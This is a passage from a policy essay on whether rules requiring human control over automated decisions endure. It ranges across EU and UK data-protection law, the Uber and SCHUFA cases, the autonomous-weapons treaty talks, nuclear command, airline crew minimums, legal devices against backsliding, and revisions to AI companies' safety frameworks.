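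In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, tried to prevent this with guidelines stating that a token review does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The very quick reviews reported at Cigna could hardly meet that test. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed the guidelines in 2018.

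California has since written a similar test into its privacy rules, and the related duties start on 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Neither test sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a court must judge each arrangement from whatever evidence the company produces.

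A lawsuit by Uber drivers shows how uncertain that judgement can be. The drivers had lost their accounts over suspected fraud and argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases. An Amsterdam court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. Such a review could presumably run for years without the company or the people affected knowing whether it was legal.

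### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA answered only in general terms. It argued that it had made no decision, since it only supplied the score and the lender decided how to use it.

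The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have had no one to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a ban that applies whether or not people invoke it.

This ruling moved the rule's focus from formal towards effective authority. The lender had the right to decide, as the boss does in Aghion and Tirole's model, but the score determined the outcome in most cases. However, the court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as strong, and the lender's override rate alone is not enough to determine that.

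A wider ban also creates demand for new exceptions. A credit bureau usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it can't easily use the contract exception. In 2024 the German government proposed a law that would have given credit scoring its own legal basis.

In February 2025 the same court made automated decisions easier to contest by ruling that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo notes that a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the secret to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court used this ruling to give a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

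### The fine against Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and permanently when ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

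The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, wanted such decisions "looked at first by a human being". The timing matters because a driver whose account was restored after a week would still have lost a week's pay.

Uber has appealed, so a court could still reduce or cancel the fine. In the drivers' lawsuit, Uber argued that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, but the authority concluded that nobody had been involved in the decisions. The authority therefore did not have to decide how much review is enough, which is likely to be the harder question for most companies.

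The size of Uber's €825 million fine suggests that the rule now has serious force. It is more than 300 times the €2.6 million that Italy's regulator fined the delivery company Foodinho in 2021, partly for failing to protect its couriers from automated decisions. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover, or 46 percent of the legal maximum.

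The delay is less encouraging. A driver who lost an account in 2018 waited eight years for the authority's decision, and the appeal will lengthen the wait. Part of the delay was procedural. The case began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the CNIL. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority had to lead the investigation and agree its decision with other European regulators. In August, three earlier Dutch fines against Uber were still unresolved.

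At a discount rate of 5 percent, a fine of €825 million paid after eight years is worth about €558 million at the start, so delay alone does not make it cheap. The likelihood a company assigns to being fined matters more. If a company in 2018 had put the chance at one in ten, it would have expected to lose only about €56 million, which might be less than the cost of employing reviewers in every country.

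Detection also depended on people complaining about decisions that Uber had not properly explained to them. Power plants under the acid rain cap had to report their own emissions, but no company has to tell a regulator how many decisions its software makes alone. The authority says that Uber has stopped the violations, but the drivers receive nothing from the fine and would have to claim compensation separately.

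### Britain's move from ban to permission

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since deliberately loosened Article 22, the rule against fully automated decisions. In 2021 a government task force recommended abolishing the article. Most respondents to the consultation opposed the idea, and ministers dropped it in 2022.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rule but did not abolish it. Since 5 February 2026, an organisation has been able to take significant decisions by software alone without relying on a contract, a specific law or explicit consent. It must still tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide a person to step in if they ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

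Suppose an employer's software marks 10,000 job applicants for rejection. Under the EU rule, a person has to consider the applications properly before the employer rejects anyone, unless an exception applies. Under the British rule, the software can reject them all, and a person reviews only the cases of applicants who ask. If 12 percent asked, the share of Medicare refusals that patients or their doctors appealed, a person would review 1,200 applications and the other 8,800 rejections would stand. However, the gap between a ban with exceptions and a permission with safeguards is smaller than it sounds, because an EU employer that could use the contract or consent exception would be in much the same position as a British one.

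Supporters of the change argue that the old exceptions were narrow and hard to interpret, which discouraged organisations from automating decisions even where it would have helped people. If software decides faster and at least as accurately, a person who can correct its mistakes may protect applicants better than one who has to approve every decision. But this protection depends on people knowing that something went wrong and having the time and confidence to complain.

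The Act also writes the regulators' idea into law by making "meaningful human involvement" the test of whether a decision is solely automated. This should make token review harder to defend. But a minister can, with Parliament's approval, specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. A future government could therefore weaken the standard without changing the main rule, much as some American states lowered their pass marks while keeping the goal of universal proficiency.

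### The European Commission's attempt

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed smaller changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows the Commission's wording. It would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. The contract exception would have applied even if a person could have made the decision.

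The Commission's reason was legal certainty. The exception covers automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. If "necessary" meant that no person could make the decision, the exception would hardly ever apply, because a person could in principle decide almost anything.

The Working Party's guidelines are slightly less strict. They give the example of an employer that may need software to shortlist candidates from tens of thousands of applications. So the proposal would have mattered most where human review was practical. A lender with 200 applications a day and ten staff who can each decide 20 could have its staff decide them all, so it would struggle to show that automation was necessary. A lender with 20,000 applications a day and the same staff would have a better case. Under the Commission's wording, even the lender with 200 applications could have used the exception.

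EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected to both changes. It argued that the first would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that the second would greatly expand companies' discretion. The second objection seems stronger, because the change to the contract exception would clearly have allowed more decisions without a person. The first change would have allowed automated decisions "only where" certain conditions held, which still forbids them in all other cases, and this wording would arguably have removed the old doubt about whether people must claim the protection. Courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly, though, so replacing the ban with a conditional permission might have had some effect.

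The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, first dropped the changes and then seem to have brought one back. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the February compromise because it appeared to remove the changes to Article 22. But the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a later draft dated 22 June, appears to combine the old right with the new contract exception. A person would again have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, but a company could still automate a decision that its staff could make. The draft also says that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one, but this would not require the company to consider using a person.

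Supporters of reform disliked the Council's approach to the wider package. The law firm Noerr reported that the Commission feared the Council's amendments could undermine simplification and legal certainty. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council for deleting a narrower definition of personal data and leaving too much to the regulators who enforce the law. These complaints were mainly about other articles, but they rest on a similar argument, that a vague rule also does harm because cautious companies avoid useful things the law would have allowed.

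The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' final negotiating position on 21 October. The June wording on Article 22 probably survived. White's summary of the main changes to the GDPR, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, does not mention Article 22. The late changes that Rijo (2026) describes in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* concerned trade secrets and the burden on small companies.

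None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its position before the two sides can negotiate, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February, which would be too late to meet EU leaders' target of agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026. Until the two sides agree, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

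### Drift, deliberate revision or both?

Changes to the text of the rule have mostly been deliberate. Governments published proposals, gave reasons and held votes, and some changes strengthened the rule. Most of the reasons for loosening it would also still hold if people were doing their part well. Human review costs money and takes time even when the reviewers are excellent. Neither the British government nor the Commission argued that people should make fewer decisions because they had been making them badly. The same is broadly true of the EU's postponement of the AI Act's oversight rules.

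The French change of 2018 is harder to classify. Less than a year after the CNIL found that the state had broken the rule, France passed a law permitting what the CNIL had condemned, which looks like a standard being lowered to match performance. But the government also brought people back into university admissions decisions, the GDPR expressly let countries authorise automated decisions by law, and the French conditions were fairly strict.

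The case for drift is stronger in how organisations apply the rule. Under the necessity test, a company can benefit from losing its human reviewers. If the lender with ten reviewers dismisses eight of them, it can handle only 40 of its 200 daily applications by hand. It can then argue more strongly that automation is necessary, although it created that need itself. This is close to Meadows' trap, because weaker performance by people would justify a lower standard for them. A regulator could prevent this by asking what the company could reasonably do with adequate staff. The Commission's wording would also remove the incentive to cut reviewers, but only by dropping the question of whether people could do the work.

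Policy drift is also possible, because Article 22 covers only decisions that software takes alone, and many organisations now use AI to advise a person who signs the decision. As this practice spreads, the article could protect people in a shrinking share of important decisions without anyone amending it. The SCHUFA ruling works against this by treating some advice as a decision. Nobody seems to have counted how many decisions European organisations have automated since 1978, or how often their reviewers change the result, so it is impossible to tell which effect has been larger.

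The strictest part of the 1978 law has changed the least. French judges still can't base a decision about someone's behaviour on an automated assessment of their personality. The ban may have lasted partly because it was easy for the courts to follow. For decades they had no such software, and they don't face competition from cheaper rivals.

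## Do human-control rules survive military and commercial competition?

French courts risk little by keeping people in charge, because a slow court doesn't lose its cases to a faster one. But armies and airlines have rivals, so if keeping a person in charge makes them slower or more expensive, they may abandon a standard they would all like to keep.

### Why a shared preference may not be enough

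Suppose two countries each decide whether a person must approve every strike by their autonomous weapons. The numbers in the table show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice.

| This country's choice | The other keeps people in | The other automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps people in | 4 | 0 |
| Automates | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both keep people in the loop, but a country does worst if it is the only one to do so. If a country thinks the other will comply with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from keeping people in the loop and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from automating. It should therefore keep people in the loop only if *p* is above two-thirds. Even a country that wants the standard will automate if it is only 60 percent sure that its rival will comply.

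Restraint is harder to justify when there are more rivals. Suppose restraint is a mistake if even one rival cheats, and each rival independently has a 95 percent chance of complying. With eight rivals, the chance that all of them comply is 66 percent, just below the threshold.

Inspections could help by raising *p*, and better defences could help by making it less harmful to be the only country that complies. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one-half. But if automating against a restrained rival were worth 5, each country would do better by automating, regardless of what the other did. Only a penalty would then hold the standard in place, even if the countries trusted each other.

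How much human approval slows a military operation depends on the task. A missile that travels at 900 metres a second and first appears 18 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If several arrive together, an officer who needs five seconds to approve each shot could deal with at most four, which is why navies have long had ship defences that can fire automatically once a person switches that mode on. There is more time to choose targets for a planned campaign. In the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, the US military picked out almost 1,000 targets with help from a chatbot made by Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). If 20 officers had been on duty throughout, each target could have had almost half an hour of one officer's time. Such review requires staff and adds some delay, which a large military could probably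 accept.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Even if each party independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, all 128 would accept it only 28 percent of the time.

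Most countries at the November conference wanted to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed the negotiations before the conference, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

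*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. The table starts with the mandate that countries gave an expert group in 2023, as quoted in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026).

| Date | Task |
|---|---|
| 2023 mandate | "Consider and formulate" elements of an instrument |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
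| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia made the last objections. It reportedly refused both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also attributes the failure to Russia. Løvold holds the United States responsible too, for weakening the text earlier in the week. The meetings were closed, and Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the wording of the final mandate is not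 in dispute.

The result is weaker than what the majority wanted, but it is a small advance on 2023 because countries have now agreed to work on an instrument rather than only on elements of one. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty. The talks can last until 2028, and either Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules at the end.

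Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March. The argument has some merit, since the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon. But both countries also have a military reason to avoid new restrictions. In September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for autonomous warfare, on the grounds that military purchasing was not keeping up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). By December the Pentagon had set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Buying drones faster doesn't by itself remove people from decisions about using them, but it does suggest that the United States sees more danger in falling behind than in moving too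 quickly.

The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had kept to it for years but began to leave in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack.

### What the proposed wording would fix

Since 2012, a US Defense Department directive, last revised in 2023, has required autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that no single level suits every weapon, and that judgment does not mean manual control. A commander who sends a drone to search an area for enemy radars and destroy them may therefore satisfy the rule even if nobody sees the radars before the drone hits them.

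The directive does require senior officials to review certain weapons before the military develops or uses them. But the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking anyone abroad. IANS reports that President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 and that the new version had not appeared by late September.

The convention's expert group worked on a different phrase. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the use of autonomous weapons. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate", but the draft added measures that make it more specific. Countries should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of strikes a weapon can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and people should be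 able to deactivate it in time.

Limits like these can make a breach easy to recognise. If a drone is limited to two hours, 25 square kilometres and three strikes, a fourth strike is a breach. But the draft contained no numbers, so a country could have chosen 200 hours and 300 strikes. It also said countries "should" take these measures, which is weaker than "must". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the draft did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack human control altogether.

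The same statement asked the group to restore a deleted requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for it. The group's July 2026 draft included one, which the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed in a working paper, ICRC (2026), but it disappeared again in September. IANS, relaying the Washington Post and Human Rights Watch, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day and also removed a provision that people must review AI-identified targets before an attack. The final report still treats human judgement and control as necessary for complying with the law.

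The table compares the US phrase with the two proposals.

| Requirement | A clear breach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US directive) | A weapon that leaves commanders no room for judgment | How much judgment, whose and when |
| "Context-appropriate" judgement and control, with limits on use (December 2025 draft) | Use with no limit on targets, time, area or number of strikes | How tight the limits must be |
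| Human review of targets that AI identifies (removed in September 2026) | An attack on a target that nobody reviewed | How long and how carefully to look |

The deleted provision came closest to reserving a decision for people, but it would have let an officer approve a target in a second or two. California's rule for health insurers has the same weakness.

The definition of an autonomous weapon also became harder to apply. The December draft described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology, whereas the September report requires only that the parts operate together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, one sensor might find a target today and another tomorrow. It may therefore be impossible to tell in advance which parts make up the weapon, and an inspector would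 then struggle to know what to inspect.

This is not quite the drift that Meadows described, because nobody proposed weaker wording in response to officers reviewing targets badly, and the stronger wording was never in force. Drift could still begin in the next round if negotiators treat the September text as normal and bargain down from it. Meadows' second antidote would suggest starting from the strongest draft so far, probably July's, although no country had formally agreed to it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) takes the more practical view that the September report falls short of the progress made but is good enough to begin negotiations.

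### Human control of nuclear weapons

Rivals have found it easier to make promises about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement was political, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it.

A month later the US Congress added a similar principle to its annual defence act, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions about nuclear weapons. A statement of policy in law is more formal than a summit communiqué, but this one creates no offence and does not change the president's own authority.

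The next summit, where Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, is less well documented. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

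If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding extends to all military decisions, far more than the one from Lima covers. But it may demand less in each case, because a person who watches a screen while software chooses targets is involved in the decision but doesn't control it. Without an agreed text, neither government could show that the other had broken its word.

Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons are easier partly because countries give up so little by making them. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a country with submarines at sea can retaliate even after its cities and bases are destroyed. Removing the human decision would save a few minutes at most and would add the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A leader also has a personal reason not to hand this power to a machine. Most nuclear governments would probably keep people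 in charge whatever their rivals did, so the promise mainly commits them to what they already wanted to do.

The Soviet Union is the partial exception. In the 1980s its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond, so they built Perimeter, a system to make retaliation possible after their deaths. By most accounts, it still left the last step to a few officers in a bunker, so competition pushed the decision down the ranks without removing people from it.

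Control of the final decision also doesn't guarantee an informed one. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. If AI systems come to sort the warnings and rank the options, a president may have only a few minutes to judge a recommendation that nobody nearby can check. The president would keep formal authority, but the system would have much of the effective authority. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy required human involvement in actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them, while the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use the weapons.

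### How many pilots does an airliner need?

Airlines have been removing people from the cockpit for seventy years. In the early 1950s, a long ocean flight might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radios let pilots do the radio operator's job, and by the 1970s electronic navigation had replaced most navigators. The flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical systems, lasted longest of the three.

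American rules once required a flight engineer on any airliner above 80,000 pounds. In the mid-1960s the Federal Aviation Administration replaced this fixed limit with a test of whether the crew could manage the workload. Pilots' unions objected when manufacturers designed larger jets for two people, and in 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force to settle the dispute. It examined accident records and cockpit workload, and concluded that a third crew member was not justified on safety grounds. Airliners designed for two pilots then became normal, even on the longest routes, where extra pilots are on board so the crew can take turns resting.

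Cost was clearly a motive for removing the flight engineer, but the change looks more like a reasoned revision than drift. Automatic systems had taken over much of the engineer's work, and an outside body examined the evidence before two-person crews became standard on large jets. Nobody argued for removing flight engineers because they had become careless. The earlier crew reductions are easier to defend, since most of the work had disappeared.

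The best objection is that accident statistics are poor evidence about rare emergencies. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulic controls over Iowa. The captain, co-pilot and flight engineer steered it with the engines, helped by an off-duty instructor who happened to be on board, and 184 of the 296 people survived. Two pilots alone might have done worse. One such case can't show that every flight needs a third crew member, but it does show that a crew sized for ordinary work may lack the people it needs in an emergency.

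The current dispute is over whether one pilot can fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. A flight that now needs three pilots might need only two. If each pilot costs an airline $200 an hour, removing one would save $2,400 on a 12-hour flight, or $8 for each of 300 passengers. The saving per passenger is a small part of a fare, but the total over thousands of flights is large. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on the idea for long-haul flights.

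The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of such flights and published the results in 2025. The researchers found that, with present cockpits, it was not possible to show that these flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. They were concerned about a pilot falling ill or asleep while alone, mistakes that no colleague catches, and the time a resting pilot needs to wake up and understand a problem.

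A traditional calculation in aviation medicine shows how much a second pilot can improve safety. Doctors let a pilot fly with a colleague if the pilot's risk of sudden incapacity is no more than 1 percent a year, or about one in a million per hour. The calculation assumes that incapacity is dangerous only during take-off and landing, about a tenth of the flight, and that the colleague fails to take over one time in a hundred. The risk of a crash from this cause is then about one in a billion per hour, the same level engineers aim for with catastrophic equipment failures.

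Supporters of the change can reply that both pilots would be back in their seats for take-off and landing. That is a fair answer on sudden illness, but not on fatigue or uncaught mistakes. Supporters also had to show that flying with one pilot at the controls was as safe as flying with two, and they could not. EASA did not have to prove that it was dangerous. If better cockpits one day allow supporters to show that it is as safe, the minimum could fall, and the reduction would be justified rather than drift.

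A rule on crew size, however, does not set a standard for the pilots' skill. Two pilots who rarely fly by hand would satisfy it even if neither could land safely after the automation failed.

### Why did the outcomes differ?

The three cases differ in ways that help explain why some standards held.

| | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear use | Airline crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others verify compliance? | Hardly, since new software can remove the human step | Hardly, since command systems are secret | Easily, by counting pilots and checking records |
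| How many parties must agree? | 128 under the convention | Two for the 2024 statement; nine countries have the weapons | Many airlines, but regulators can bind them |
| What does compliance cost? | A lot where seconds count, less for planned strikes | Very little | Pilots' pay, which rivals must also bear |
| Is failure visible? | Often not, because a wrong strike may resemble other mistakes | Near misses are usually secret, and an actual failure would be catastrophic | Yes, because investigators publish accident reports |

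Some human-control rules can survive without verification. Nobody can inspect another country's nuclear command system, but the promise to keep people in charge is credible because breaking it would bring so little advantage. Airlines would save money with fewer pilots, but a regulator can enforce the same minimum on all the airlines in its market, so one that complies doesn't lose business to one that cheats. Rules for autonomous weapons lack both protections, at least in fast combat, because countries would gain more by breaking them and no regulator can enforce them on every country.

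This suggests starting with the military decisions where requiring a person is the smallest disadvantage, such as approving targets hours before a planned attack. An agreement between a few leading powers might also be easier to reach than one that needs 128 countries. But three cases are too few to show which difference matters most, and the weapons talks might have failed for other reasons, including the war in Ukraine.

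In most civilian uses of AI, as in aviation, a national regulator can impose the same rule on every company in its market, such as all the banks or insurers. An inspector can count reviewers as easily as pilots but, as with weapons, can't tell from the records whether the reviewers thought about their cases. A company that gives each reviewer 200 cases a day can undercut one that gives each reviewer 20, and both can report that a person decided every case. Unless the regulator tests the quality of review, for example with planted errors, competition will favour the company whose reviewers spend the least time on each case.

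## What would keep such standards in force politically?

A regulator that tests reviewers with planted errors will probably have failures to report every year, because performance under a fixed standard tends to settle a little below it, even when people are trying to meet it. A minister can end these reports by paying for more reviewers or by lowering the standard, and lowering the standard costs less.

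The people who want a lower standard are also easier to organise. Suppose a review requirement costs 20 banks $10 million a year each and is worth $15 a year to each of 20 million customers. The rule is worth keeping, because customers gain $300 million a year and banks lose $200 million. But each bank has good reason to hire lobbyists, while few customers would spend an evening defending the rule for $15. Mancur Olson, an economist, analysed this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The imbalance is worse for rules that protect human authority over AI than for most rules, because some of the people who benefit won't need to take a function back from AI for another twenty years.

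A rule lasts longer if it gives somebody powerful a reason to defend it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared how American reforms fared after Congress passed them. The acid rain cap gave power companies allowances they could own and sell, so they had something to lose if Congress scrapped it. The tax reform of 1986 closed loopholes without creating a similar group of defenders, and later Congresses opened many new loopholes.

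### Constitutions and supermajorities

Congress needed only ordinary laws to abandon its deficit targets. In 2009 Germany put a similar limit into its constitution, which parliament can change only with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. The federal government may normally run a deficit of no more than 0.35 percent of GDP, after adjusting for the state of the economy.

The Constitutional Court enforced the limit in November 2023, when it stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The resulting shortfall helped to break up the governing coalition a year later. Public debt had fallen from about 80 percent of GDP in 2010 to below 60 percent in 2019, although low interest rates and steady growth helped. But critics blamed the limit for neglected railways and bridges, and in March 2025 parliament exempted most defence spending and created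 a €500 billion infrastructure fund. The outgoing parliament held the vote after an election because parties that might have blocked the change were about to hold more than a third of the seats.

Supermajorities protect bad rules just as well as good ones. In 1978 California's voters put Proposition 13 into the state constitution. It limits property tax to about 1 percent of a home's assessed value, which can rise by at most 2 percent a year until the owner sells. The owner of a house assessed at $100,000 in 1978 would pay about $2,590 in 2026, on an assessed value of about $259,000. A neighbour who had just bought an identical house for $1 million would pay about $10,000. It is hard to justify charging one household nearly four times as much as another for the same house, though supporters value the security the rule gives older owners. Only another statewide vote can change the rule, and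 in 2020 voters narrowly rejected a proposal to end this protection for large commercial properties.

A constitution that reserved 30 percent of benefit decisions for people could cause similar trouble, because the reviewers would defend the rule to protect their jobs, however good AI became.

### Bans on backsliding

A non-regression clause, or ban on backsliding, lets officials tighten a standard but not loosen it. The clearest test involved air conditioners. American law forbids the Energy Department to weaken an efficiency standard it has issued for household appliances. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30 percent more efficient than the old minimum. The Bush administration cut this to 20 percent. Several states, environmental groups and consumer groups sued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court restored the stricter standard,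 which took effect in 2006.

The ban worked because it was clear and outsiders could go to court. But it binds the department and not Congress, which cancelled a new standard for gas tankless water heaters by resolution in May 2025.

Since 1987 the Clean Water Act has contained a similar ban for factories and sewage works. Each needs a permit, normally lasting five years, that limits its discharges, and the next permit generally can't be looser. There are exceptions, for instance if the plant has changed substantially or new information has come to light. Another exception, very close to Meadows' trap, applies if a plant has installed the required equipment, run it properly and still missed its limit. The regulator may then relax the limit to the level the plant achieved.

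This lets the standard fall to match performance, but only after the plant has shown that it tried, and never below the national minimum for its industry. A floor for human review could work the same way. If the floor were 60 percent of planted errors, an agency whose reviewers caught only 52 percent could ask for a floor of 52 if it had given them the required time and training, but not if it had dismissed half of them. No agency's floor could go below, say, 50 percent.

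The effect of this ban on water quality is hard to separate from that of the permits themselves. The ban also has gaps. It did not protect the wetlands that lost federal protection in 2023, because the Supreme Court changed which waters the law covers rather than the limits themselves. A plant that applies for renewal on time can also keep its old permit until the regulator acts, so a limit may stay the same for years after better equipment becomes available.

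Non-regression clauses in trade agreements have been weaker. The agreement between the EU and Britain forbids either side to lower its labour or environmental protection "in a manner affecting trade or investment". The United States lost the first labour case under its trade agreement with Central America because of a similar condition. In 2017, nine years after unions first complained, arbitrators found that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders protecting 74 workers, but that the United States had not proved the required effect on trade. A clause that protected human authority only when its loss affected trade would probably fail in the same way.

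### Auditors, reviews and lawsuits

Outside auditors can help only if they are independent of the companies they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for soot and dust exceeded the limit, but the true figure was 59 percent. In a trial with 473 factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned some auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories cut their pollution. This evidence is unusually strong, and the same three changes would be easy to apply to tests with planted errors.

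Automatic review is meant to prevent policy drift, but officials can miss the deadlines. The law on appliances requires the Energy Department to reconsider its standards regularly. By late 2020 the department had missed its deadlines for 25 types of product, and it agreed to a timetable only after states and campaign groups sued. If a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it, its opponents only have to wait, as they did with the ten-year American ban on some semi-automatic weapons, which ended in 2004. A floor for human authority should therefore stay in force even if nobody completes the review.

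The right to sue lets people who care about a standard try to enforce it without waiting for an official. Since 2008, Illinois has let people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, for at least $1,000 per violation, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce a similar law, and the office did not sue anyone under it until 2022. Officials can be very effective when they do act, though, as Meta paid $1.4 billion to settle that lawsuit.

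Large damages can also turn lawmakers against a rule. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan counted as a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated it might owe $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints. The next year the legislature limited each person to one payment. As with the acid rain fines, a penalty seems to last longer if courts can realistically impose it.

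### How AI companies have revised their own standards

AI companies' safety frameworks have few of these protections. In these mostly voluntary documents, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks rather than benefit claims, but they include promises to delay or stop a system, and the power to do so is one of the most basic forms of human authority. Their versions are dated, so readers can see which promises lasted.

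Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy eight times.

The first revision, in October 2024, contains a small change that looks like drift. The policy had required tests every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of changes that the short interval had led to rushed tests of lower quality. That reason would hold even if every round had been on time, so the change is defensible, although the late round seems to have prompted it.

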